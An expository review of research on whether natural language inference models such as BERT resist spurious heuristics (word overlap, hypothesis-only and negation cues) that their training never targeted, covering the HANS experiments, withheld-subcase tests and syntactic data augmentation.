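# Do natural language inference models avoid spurious heuristics they never met in training?

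## The task, the heuristics and what "never seen in training" means

In natural language inference (NLI), which older papers call recognising textual entailment, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, contradiction if it must then be false, and neutral otherwise. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to crowdworkers with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails "There are animals outdoors." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs may not be puppies and may not be chasing a stick. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

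In each of these pairs, the label follows from the relation between the two sentences' meanings, called the core relation. A model can often reach the same label with a heuristic, a surface rule such as checking how many words the sentences share. A heuristic often gives the right label in the training data, but it is not a valid inference. The literature also calls heuristics shortcuts, biases or spurious features. Researchers have several ways to train a model away from a heuristic they know about. It is harder to establish whether the same model then also resists heuristics that the training never addressed, partly because "never" can mean several things.

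### The datasets and the models

Before 2015, hand-labelled collections for the task had at most about 10,000 pairs, too few to train neural networks well. Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 workers, showed them captions without the photos, and asked them to write three new sentences per caption, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. This produced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used nearly the same procedure but took its premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, telephone calls and travel guides. The resulting corpus, MultiNLI (MNLI), has 392,702 training pairs from five of the genres. Its test set has a "matched" half from those five and a "mismatched" half from the other five.

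Much of the early work on NLI heuristics concerns BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT* and trained in two steps. During pretraining, the model learns from unlabelled books and Wikipedia articles to fill in masked words and to judge whether one passage really followed another. During fine-tuning, it gets a new output layer, and all of its parameters are adjusted using labelled examples of a single task. For NLI, the new layer adds only three rows of 768 weights to the 110 million parameters of the smaller version of BERT, so fine-tuning mostly adjusts weights that pretraining has already set. The larger version scored 86.7% on matched MNLI, a record at the time, but BERT is no longer a leading model. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports that OLMo 3 32B, a large language model (LLM) with public training data,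 scored 89.3% without any fine-tuning on the task.

BERT's score on the matched half comes from an in-distribution test, whose examples come from the same source as the training data. Any rule that works in training also works there, whether or not it relies on the core relation. An out-of-distribution test draws its examples differently, so a heuristic may stop working while the core relation still determines the label.

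### Why a model keeps a rule that usually works

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on in-distribution tests and fail on out-of-distribution ones. Its toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. Shape, size and position all separate the two classes perfectly, so nothing in the data singles out shape as the intended rule. The network learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the class.

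In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) identified three such heuristics for NLI, all of which predict entailment from shared words. They also counted the MNLI training pairs on which each heuristic gives the right label (supporting examples) and those on which it gives the wrong one (counterexamples).

| Heuristic | Predicts entailment if the hypothesis... | Premise and hypothesis on which it fails | Supporting examples | Counterexamples |
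|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | is a complete unit in the premise's parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

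A complete grammatical unit of the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and an unbroken run uses only words from the premise. The 261 counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic therefore include the 72 to the subsequence heuristic, which in turn include the 58 to the constituent heuristic. The sentence about the artist is a counterexample to all three, while the sentence about the doctor's pay is a counterexample only to lexical overlap.

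These numbers largely explain why a model would keep such a rule. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln *p* over all training pairs, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. On a supporting example, the heuristic alone can bring *p* close to 1. The loss on that pair and its gradient are then close to 0, so the pair barely changes the model, whether *p* is high because of what the sentences mean or because of the words they share. Only counterexamples train the model away from the heuristic. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 1% on all 261 counterexamples to lexical overlap. The loss on each is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, but averaged over all 392,702 pairs, they add only about 0.003, compared with an average loss of 1.1 for a model that guesses evenly among the three labels. Getting all 261 wrong lowers training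 accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

A large network could also memorise the 261 exceptions and apply the overlap rule to everything else. McCoy and colleagues found that in 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these pairs more easily with a second heuristic, labelling all such pairs contradiction, and leave its overlap rule unchanged.

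### Cues in the hypothesis alone

Some heuristics ignore the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set and 53.9% of matched MNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran a similar check on ten datasets and beat that baseline on six.

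These heuristics probably come from the way people write under time pressure. A worker who needs a true sentence generalises, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". For a sentence that might be true, the worker adds a purpose or a cause, and for a false one, a negation. These habits carry over between genres, as the classifier of Gururangan and colleagues still reached 52.3% on mismatched MNLI. So although a test on unfamiliar genres is out-of-distribution in topic and style, all of these heuristics may still work on it. The habits are not limited to crowdworkers either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that the same kind of classifier also succeeds on hypotheses written by LLMs.

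Models given both sentences also appear to use these cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the matched MNLI test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled each pair correctly. DIIN, a strong NLI model of the time, scored 87.6% on the pairs the classifier got right and 64.1% on the rest. The gap is large, though some of it may come from the remaining pairs being harder for other reasons.

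The best-known cue of this type is negation. In SNLI and MNLI, words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in the hypothesis point strongly to contradiction. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in SNLI hypotheses, all in contradictions. The rule has more exceptions in MNLI. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses a training split of 206,175 pairs, of which 1,521 are entailments with one of those four words. These exceptions are a small share of the split, but they are several times as numerous as the counterexamples to lexical overlap in the whole corpus.

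Negation affects meaning, so a model that ignored it would be no better. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) attributes the bias to the relation between a feature and the label, which can change between training and test, rather than to the feature itself. The model should instead read "not" together with the premise.

### Three meanings of "never seen"

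Whether a model has seen a heuristic in training depends on what the training data contained about that heuristic, not on whether the test pairs are new. Nearly every test pair is absent from the training set, but a model can apply an old heuristic to a new sentence. A heuristic is targeted if someone has designed extra data, or a change to the training loss, to counter it, which is called debiasing. A heuristic can be untargeted in three quite different situations.

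In one of them, researchers add counterexamples for some sentence constructions to the training data but withhold those for another, which they use only for testing. The heuristic still works in the original training data, and the model has seen counterexamples only for related constructions. McCoy and colleagues did this with HANS, their test set of 30,000 sentence pairs built from thirty templates, or subcases. They trained BERT on some subcases and tested it on others, with mixed results.

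Passing a withheld subcase shows that the correction generalized beyond the templates used in training, but not necessarily far beyond them. For example, a model trained on counterexamples like "The doctor near the actor danced" might correctly reject "The artist slept" as a consequence of "If the artist slept, the actor ran". It may be handling "if" properly, or it may only have become less likely to predict entailment when sentences share words, which is quite likely because the heuristics are nested. Replacing "if" with "because" would help to distinguish these explanations. "Because the artist slept, the actor ran" does entail that the artist slept, but a model that had only become less likely to predict entailment would tend to reject that too.

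A heuristic is hidden from a training procedure if it works in the training data and the procedure does not target it, with counterexamples present only at whatever rate they happen to occur. For example, the negation cue is hidden from a debiasing method that deals only with word overlap, even though researchers have known about the cue for years.

Passing this test is harder and more informative, because it would show that the procedure weakens reliance on heuristics it was not designed for. The same model must also be tested without debiasing, since a model that never used the negation cue will pass too. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, a theoretical study of shortcuts, Alavi (2026) points out that two accounts of how the data arose can both fit every training example but differ on which feature will remain reliable. If a model resists a hidden heuristic, something other than the training data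 must have helped, such as pretraining, the architecture, or an assumption built into the debiasing method. Clumsy debiasing can also create a hidden heuristic. Gururangan and colleagues observed that deleting all contradictions with the word "no" would leave "no" mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a cue for those labels.

In the remaining case, the cue does not predict the label in the NLI training data, so any reliance on it must come from pretraining. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes two candidates in LLMs. With attestation bias, the model relies too much on what it has memorised about a statement when the question is whether the premise supports it. With relative frequency bias, it uses how common the words are to guess the direction of entailment. For example, "sprint" entails "run", and "run" is the more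 common word. If a model resists such a cue, either it did not learn the habit in pretraining or fine-tuning overrode it. We would learn little about debiasing from this result, because the labelled data never made the cue useful.

Deciding that a cue belongs in this last group requires counting how often it appears with each label in the training data. Word frequency may not belong there for a model trained on SNLI, because workers often wrote entailed sentences by replacing a specific word with a general and probably more common one. Word overlap bias seems to come from fine-tuning. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) tested BERT on HANS before any fine-tuning, by having it fill in the label as a masked word, and found similar accuracy on examples that support the overlap heuristic and on counterexamples. The bias appeared after fine-tuning on as few as 16 examples.

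### Why passing on familiar heuristics is not enough

A model that passes tests for overlap, negation and every other named heuristic may still not use the core relation. The crudest way to pass is to reverse a heuristic. A model that answers "not entailed" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words gets every HANS counterexample right. Supporting examples, where the heuristic gives the correct answer, expose this trick but not a model that has switched to an untested cue. Hypothesis length could be such a cue, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral.

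Researchers also cannot certify that a dataset has no cues left. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) note in *Beyond Leaderboards* that a dataset may still contain cues even if a hypothesis-only classifier does no better than chance on it. Some cues, such as word overlap, depend on both sentences and cannot be detected from either one alone.

The concern still applies to current models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from NLI pairs, which removes much of what a reader would need to judge the core relation. They used 368 new pairs, built on text from after 1 September 2026 so that none of the eight LLMs they tested could have seen them before. All eight kept more of their above-chance accuracy on pairs in MNLI's style than on pairs written without MNLI's best-known cues. Deleting function words such as negations, instead of nouns, reversed this advantage. The models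 can evidently exploit the cues when little else is left. When the nouns are present, a model could label an ordinary MNLI pair correctly by using either the cue or the meaning. Only a pair on which the two lead to different labels can show which one it used.

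## Withholding parts of the HANS test: the 2019 experiments

McCoy and colleagues built HANS so that word overlap and the core relation give different labels on exactly half of its pairs. A model that relies on overlap gets that half wrong and the other half right, which is much easier to recognise than a slightly lower average score. They then used the same templates to train models on some counterexamples while withholding others.

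### The construction of HANS

For each of the three overlap heuristics, the team wrote ten templates. The heuristic gives the right label for five, in which the premise entails the hypothesis, and the wrong label for the other five. One template for the subsequence heuristic has the premise "The N1 P the N2 V" and the hypothesis "The N2 V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. Filling the slots gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each template produced 1,000 of the 30,000 pairs.

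The heuristics are nested, so the team made sure no pair fell into more than one of the three groups. In the lexical overlap pairs, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of the premise's words, and in the subsequence pairs it is never a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

Templates also make it easier to exclude other cues. A model could reject "The book read the student" just because books cannot read, so HANS uses nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction. Some subcases depend on verbs that can take either a noun or a whole clause, as in "believed the lawyer" and "believed the lawyer saw the officer". For these, HANS uses only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant use, so a model cannot fail merely because that use was missing from the training set.

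HANS has two labels instead of three because contradictory and neutral pairs are often hard to tell apart in its sentences. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests neutral, but most readers would assume he did not, which suggests contradiction. If a model trained on MNLI scores neutral or contradiction highest, its answer counts as "not entailed". Merging the two labels before training gave similar results.

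### Four models and two groups of people

McCoy and colleagues expected models to adopt the lexical overlap heuristic because MNLI contains 2,158 examples that support it and only 261 that contradict it. They trained four models that process sentences differently. DA matches words between the two sentences without any information about word order. ESIM processes the words of each sentence in order, and SPINN combines phrases according to a parse tree. The fourth model is the smaller version of BERT, the pretrained model described earlier.

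| Model | MNLI test set | Lexical overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

On the pairs where the premise does entail the hypothesis, every model scored at least 93% for each heuristic. Random guessing would give about 50% on both halves, so scores near zero on one half suggest that a model is consistently applying a wrong rule. BERT did best, but unevenly. It scored 50% on clauses introduced by words such as "if" and "unless", and 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

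BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed for the swaps, even though it failed on them. Earlier work had found that the same pretrained model handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT could probably represent this difference, but that the examples in MNLI did not make clear how it matters for inference. The 0% figure deserves less weight, since McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found scores from 0% to 66% on this subcase across 100 training runs.

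People find HANS harder than MNLI, but their mistakes differ from the models'. On a sample of the pairs, 95 crowdworkers averaged 76%, compared with 92% for the same population on MNLI, and three linguists averaged 97%. The 76% excludes another 105 crowdworkers who got at least one simple control question wrong. The 95 scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the rest, so a habit of accepting any hypothesis whose words appear in the premise cannot explain their errors.

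### Training on all thirty subcases

McCoy and colleagues next used the same thirty templates to generate another 30,000 pairs, none identical to a pair in HANS, and added these pairs to the MNLI training set. BERT and ESIM then scored between 99% and 100% in all six categories of HANS (three heuristics, each with entailed and non-entailed pairs). SPINN scored at least 90%. DA still reached only 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, many of which are impossible to judge without word order. BERT's accuracy on MNLI barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

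The added pairs make the overlap heuristic nearly useless in training. In MNLI alone, it gives the right label on 89% of the pairs to which it applies. Adding 15,000 supporting examples and 15,000 counterexamples lowers this to 53% (17,158 right and 15,261 wrong). A model that used only overlap on these pairs would have an average loss of at least about 0.69 on them, which would add about 0.05 to the average loss over the whole training set. In the earlier calculation for MNLI alone, getting all 261 counterexamples badly wrong added only 0.003.

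These results show that the models can learn to label such sentences, but they don't show what the models learned. A model could pass by memorising thirty sentence patterns and the label for each. The experiment also didn't establish how many counterexamples are enough. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) studied this question by adding far fewer examples.

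### Five experiments with withheld subcases

To test for memorisation, McCoy and colleagues trained each model five more times on MNLI plus 24 of the 30 subcases, withholding a different six each time so that every subcase was withheld once. Each set of six contained one entailed and one non-entailed subcase for each heuristic. The model always trained on four other kinds of counterexample to the same heuristic, so none of the experiments withheld a whole heuristic.

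The table gives BERT's accuracy on the fifteen non-entailed subcases, with example pairs that follow the templates.

| Heuristic | Withheld subcase | Premise / hypothesis | MNLI only | MNLI plus the other subcases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Subject-object swap | "The judge thanked the actor." / "The actor thanked the judge." | 0% | 100% |
| | Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the actor saw the doctor." / "The doctor saw the actor." | 25% | 97% |
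| | Relative clause | "The actor called the judge who the doctor saw." / "The judge called the doctor." | 18% | 84% |
| | Conjunction | "The actor saw the judge and the doctor." / "The judge saw the doctor." | 39% | 8% |
| | Passive | "The judge was helped by the actor." / "The judge helped the actor." | 0% | 0% |
| Subsequence | Clause as object | "The judge heard the actor resigned." / "The judge heard the actor." | 2% | 10% |
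| | Prepositional phrase on subject | "The judge near the actor shouted." / "The actor shouted." | 6% | 39% |
| | Relative clause on subject | "The judge that thanked the actor saw the doctor." / "The actor saw the doctor." | 1% | 93% |
| | Shortened relative clause | "The judge paid in the office danced." / "The judge paid in the office." | 0% | 7% |
| | Misleading object | "Before the judge moved the actor arrived." / "The judge moved the actor." | 10% | 57% |
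| Constituent | Clause under a preposition | "Unless the judge slept, the actor danced." / "The judge slept." | 50% | 100% |
| | Main clause | "Unless the judge slept, the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 0% | 17% |
| | Clause under a verb | "The judge said that the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 22% | 98% |
| | Disjunction | "The judge slept, or the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1% | 44% |
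| | Adverb | "Probably the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 8% | 84% |
| **Average** | | | **12%** | **56%** |

Accuracy rose on thirteen of the fifteen subcases. If BERT had only memorised templates, training on other templates should have made little difference, so some of what it learned carried over. But it scored about 100% on these subcases after training on all thirty, so much of that success depended on having seen the particular template. Accuracy on the withheld subcases also varied widely, with seven reaching at least 84% and five staying below 20%.

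The other models improved less in the same experiments. On withheld non-entailed subcases, ESIM averaged 35%, SPINN 34% and DA 21%, all up from 6% or less. BERT's pretraining may explain its advantage, although it also differs from the other three in architecture.

### Better at rejecting, worse at accepting

The fifteen withheld entailed subcases help show whether BERT had simply become more likely to answer "not entailed". Its average accuracy on them fell from 98% to 73%, so its accuracy across all thirty withheld subcases rose only from 55% to 64%. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

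In seven cases, the same experiment withheld both an entailed and a non-entailed version of a similar construction. These cases show most clearly whether BERT had learned to tell the two apart.

| Construction | Not entailed, before | Not entailed, after | Entailed, before | Entailed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (lexical overlap) | 25% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative clause (lexical overlap) | 18% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
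| Adverb: "probably" / "certainly" | 8% | 84% | 100% | 96% |
| Two clauses: "or" / "and" | 1% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Clause under a verb: "said" / "remembered" | 22% | 98% | 99% | 43% |
| Main clause: "unless" / "although" | 0% | 17% | 100% | 97% |
| Clause under a preposition: "unless" / "because" | 50% | 100% | 100% | 3% |

BERT generalized convincingly to the withheld adverb subcases. It learned to reject "The actor danced" after "Probably the actor danced", and still accepted it after "Certainly the actor danced". McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT learned from the remaining subcases not to accept every complete clause, and so relied on the adverb instead. It must have already learned something about these adverbs from pretraining or MNLI, because the added data contained no examples of either adverb subcase.

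The perfect score on "unless" is not a success of this kind, since BERT also rejected 97% of the entailed pairs with words such as "because", all of which it had accepted before the extra training. That training left it hardly able to distinguish the two groups, which it could partly do before. One possible cause is the "misleading object" subcase, which was still in the training data. Its premises also open with a word such as "before", its hypotheses also start with the words that come after that opening word, and the correct label is always "not entailed". The 98% for clauses under a verb has a similar weakness, because BERT now rejected more than half of the clauses that were entailed.

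### A new rule about passives

The clearest failure involves passive sentences. "The judge was helped by the actor" entails "The actor helped the judge", but not "The judge helped the actor". Before the extra training, BERT labelled both kinds of hypothesis as entailed, as the overlap heuristic predicts, so it scored 100% on the entailed passives and 0% on the non-entailed ones.

One of the five experiments withheld the entailed passives but kept the 1,000 non-entailed ones. BERT's accuracy on the entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. The training had weakened one heuristic but apparently introduced another. McCoy and colleagues think BERT had probably learned to treat every passive premise as a case of non-entailment, a rule that fits all the passive examples in the added data and requires no attention to who helped whom.

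Another experiment kept the entailed passives and withheld the non-entailed ones, and BERT again scored 0% on the withheld examples. This result is harder to interpret, because BERT might have learned that passives always signal entailment or might have kept its old overlap heuristic. All four models scored 0% on the withheld passives in both experiments, which suggests that the training examples mattered more here than the architecture. BERT handled both kinds correctly when trained on both.

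The conjunctions follow a similar pattern. When the non-entailed conjunctions were withheld, every remaining template with "and" in the premise was entailed, and BERT's accuracy on the withheld subcase fell from 39% to 8%. When entailed conjunctions of the same type were withheld instead, the added data still had "and" with both labels, and BERT scored 100% on the withheld subcase.

Even BERT's perfect score on subject-object swaps may be partly due to a surface rule. In the paper's lexical overlap templates, a model could predict entailment whenever the hypothesis starts with the premise's first noun. This rule gives the right label on seven of the ten subcases, including the swaps. It fails on both kinds of passive and on pairs such as "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" and "The judges saw the athlete". BERT scored 0%, 0% and 20% on these three when they were withheld,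 and at least 84% on each of the other seven except the non-entailed conjunctions. These scores fit the rule about as well as they fit an understanding of subjects and objects, but they don't prove that BERT used the rule.

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) show how counterexamples can have this effect in a toy experiment from *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* They trained a small recurrent network to detect a pattern in sequences of ten numbers, such as the same number appearing twice in a row. In the initial 200,000 training sequences, the number 2 appeared only when the pattern did, and always when it did, so the network could use the 2 as an easy shortcut. They then added counterexamples that contained a 2 but not the pattern, much as HANS adds pairs with shared words but no entailment.

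These additions made the network better at rejecting such counterexamples, but had no significant effect on how well it recognised the pattern when no 2 was present. When counterexamples made up less than about 1% of the data, the network's errors suggested it was moving from one rule about the number 2 to another. For the hardest pattern, it could stop relying on the 2 without properly learning the pattern. Jha and colleagues therefore warn that gains measured only on the targeted phenomenon can mislead. Their network had no pretraining, and the HANS-like pairs made up about 6% of BERT's training data, so the comparison with BERT is only suggestive.

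### Transfer to comparative sentences

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on a construction that appears in none of the thirty HANS templates. The sentences come from *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, by Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), who wanted pairs that no model could label correctly from the words alone. In the type used here, both sentences in a pair contain the same words. "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman" but entails an exact copy of itself. The vocabulary also differs from that of HANS, and many of the sentences are implausible.

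| BERT's training data | Short, not entailed | Long, not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 28% | 26% |
| MNLI plus HANS-like examples | 73% | 33% |

Accuracy on the entailed pairs was 100% throughout. The improvement on short sentences is substantial, and memorised HANS templates cannot explain it. But the new construction is still close to one in the training data, since reversing a comparison resembles swapping a subject and an object. The entailed pairs are also a weak check, because their two sentences are identical. A model that rejected every reordering of the premise would pass both halves of the test. The original collection includes pairs in which the reordered sentence is entailed, such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is less cheerful than the woman", but the lexical overlap heuristic does not apply to them because the second sentence contains a new word,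 "less".

The long sentences have noun phrases such as "the man with a red hat" in place of "the man". McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT improved less on these sentences because most HANS sentences are short. Results for InferSent, an older recurrent model, only partly support this explanation. In a talk, *Evaluating compositionality in sentences embeddings*, Dasgupta (2018) reported that InferSent scored 100% on comparatives of the length it was trained on. It scored 91.1% on long comparatives after training on short ones, but only 74.5% on short comparatives after training on long ones.

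*Analyzing machine-learned representations* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2019) reports a failure on comparatives that resembles the one on passives. InferSent's training data included certain noun phrases only in pairs that contrasted "more" with "less". The model then scored 68% on same-words pairs containing those phrases, while a version trained without the phrases scored 96%. With the two types of pair exchanged, the figures were 61% and 96%. InferSent therefore did worse when it had seen a phrase in only one type of pair than when it had never seen the phrase. Similarly, BERT did worse on the entailed passives after training on only one kind of passive than after training on no passives from HANS.

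The comparatives test a new construction, but they still target the lexical overlap heuristic, and BERT had already trained on thousands of counterexamples to it. Withholding all the constituent subcases would not have made a clean test either, because the heuristics are nested and a model might pass just by learning that shared words are not a reliable sign of entailment. Testing a heuristic outside this family, such as treating "never" in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction, would avoid that problem. McCoy and colleagues did not report whether the added examples made BERT rely more or less on such cues.

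## Teaching one sentence construction and testing others

In the experiments that withheld parts of HANS, BERT still trained on four other kinds of counterexample to each heuristic. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, by Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), tested for broader transfer from far less data. The team added at most 1,215 examples to MNLI and then tested BERT on every HANS subcase. In the most successful case, the added examples all used one construction.

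### Two explanations of BERT's failure

Min and colleagues considered two possible reasons why BERT, after training on MNLI, usually predicts entailment when the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object. Their Missed Connection Hypothesis is that BERT already learned to distinguish subjects from objects in pretraining, but MNLI has too few examples showing that this distinction matters for inference. Their Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis is that BERT's pretrained representations lack some of the syntactic information it needs.

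If BERT represents the syntax but does not use it, a few examples of one construction should get it to use that syntax, and accuracy should rise on other constructions too. If BERT does not represent the syntax, it has to learn each construction from scratch, which would take more examples and do little for accuracy on other constructions. The first hypothesis could be true of some constructions and the second of others.

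### Inversion and passivization

The team automatically edited MNLI sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos". Inversion swaps the subject and object to give "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Passivization gives either "16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection", which keeps the meaning, or "This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos", which changes it.

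The edited sentence was always the hypothesis. In one version of the data, the premise was the original MNLI premise ("There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection"). In the other, it was the unedited hypothesis, so the two sentences in an inverted pair had nearly the same words in a different order. The team labelled all inverted pairs as not entailed, which is sometimes wrong, since if the buyer met the seller, for example, the seller probably met the buyer.

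Each kind of edit came in sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 examples, and even the largest set is 0.3% the size of MNLI's training set. Min and colleagues trained BERT five times on each combination of edit and size, and fifteen times for the most successful edit. Their baseline was the average of 100 runs on MNLI alone. The repeated runs help average out the variation in BERT's HANS scores, but every run with a given set used the same added sentences, so the results don't show how much the scores depend on which sentences the team drew.

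### Transfer to other constructions

Inversion with the unedited hypothesis as the premise worked best. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, it raised average accuracy from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The table gives accuracy on non-entailed pairs by the number of inverted examples added.

| Heuristic | Construction | None | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
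| Lexical overlap | Subject-object swap | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| | Prepositional phrase | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| | Relative clause | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| | Conjunction | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| | Passive | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Subsequence | Clause as object | 2% | 3% | 47% | 50% |
| | Prepositional phrase on subject | 12% | 21% | 21% | 23% |
| | Relative clause on subject | 7% | 13% | 14% | 13% |
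| | Shortened relative clause | 0% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| | Misleading object | 6% | 9% | 41% | 25% |
| Constituent | Average of five | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |

BERT was taught only the construction in the first row. Its gains on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions favour the Missed Connection Hypothesis, since the added data contained no examples designed to teach those constructions. A control experiment with scrambled sentences and random labels brought no improvement, so BERT needed examples in which word order carried information.

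The small number of examples supports the same conclusion. Even if all 405 inverted pairs in the middle set count as counterexamples, the overlap heuristic gives the right label on about 76% of the training pairs to which it applies (2,158 of 2,824). Yet BERT labeled every swapped pair in HANS as non-entailment. The toy experiment by Jha and colleagues suggests why so few counterexamples might be enough. When the intended pattern was very easy to detect, their network learned to use it even with 10,000 examples supporting the spurious pattern for every counterexample. Pretraining may similarly have made the difference between subject and object easy for BERT to detect.

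Transfer to the other two heuristics was much weaker. Average accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 5% to 23% for the subsequence heuristic and from 13% to 18% for the constituent heuristic. Min and colleagues infer that BERT treats unbroken runs of words separately from other kinds of overlap. The main exception is the "clause as object" subcase, which they call NP/S. For example, "The managers heard the secretary resigned" does not entail "The managers heard the secretary".

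Among the lexical overlap subcases, accuracy improved least on passives, and the largest set helped less than the middle one. Training on 1,215 passivization examples led to even lower accuracy on the non-entailed passives, at 1%. Min and colleagues suggest that the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis may hold here, meaning that BERT would need many more examples to learn how passives affect inference.

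### The loss on entailed pairs

With 1,215 inverted examples, BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 96% to 77% for lexical overlap, from 99% to 85% for subsequence and from 99% to 97% for constituent. Its overall accuracy on HANS therefore rose only from 57% to 62%.

These losses make some of the gains less impressive. BERT went from rejecting 2% of the invalid NP/S pairs to rejecting 50%, but it also began to reject valid inferences of a similar form. It rejected 29% of pairs such as "The artists avoided the actors that performed" and "The artists avoided the actors", up from 1%. It still rejected the invalid pairs more often, so it had learned something about the difference, but less than one would infer from the NP/S pairs alone.

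The losses also suggest another explanation for the results on passives. In an inverted pair, the hypothesis starts with a different noun from the premise, and the label is always "not entailed". BERT could therefore have learned to reject any hypothesis that doesn't start with the premise's first noun, much like the surface rule that fitted its scores in the withheld-subcase experiments. This rule gives the right answer on the four lexical overlap subcases that improved most, but the wrong answer on both entailed and non-entailed passives. Given "The senators were helped by the managers", BERT would wrongly accept "The senators helped the managers" and wrongly reject "The managers helped the senators".

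BERT's errors fit this pattern. After training on 1,215 inverted examples, it rejected 33% of the entailed passives but only 13% of the non-entailed ones, which is worse than if it had treated the two kinds alike. The rule doesn't explain all of BERT's behavior, because it would also reject "The scientist shouted" after "The managers near the scientist shouted", which BERT usually accepted. Still, the failure on passives is only weak evidence that BERT lacks the relevant syntax, since the added examples may have taught it a rule that fails on passives.

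Training on 405 examples that mixed inversion with passivization reduced accuracy on entailed pairs less than training on inversion alone. The mixed set included both entailed and non-entailed pairs, and BERT's accuracy on entailed lexical overlap pairs was 92%. Its accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs was 64%, lower than with inversion alone. Accuracy on all of HANS was 65%, compared with 63% for 405 inverted examples, but the difference is small and the result for the mixed set comes from only five runs.

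### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Min and colleagues contrast their result with "inoculation", in which a model improves on a test set after training on a sample of it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) introduced the term in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, where they used the method to find out why models fail on difficult test sets. They took a model already trained on MNLI, trained it further on a small part of the difficult set, and tested it on the rest of that set and on MNLI. If the model then does well on both, they conclude that its original training data had a gap. If neither score changes, they attribute the failure to the model itself. If its MNLI score falls, the new examples conflict with the original training data in some way.

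They applied the method to ESIM and DA, two of the older models that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS. One difficult set adds "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses to change the word overlap, and another adds "and false is not true" to trigger the negation heuristic. After training on only 100 examples of either kind, ESIM recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost. Neither model recovered much on a set with spelling errors.

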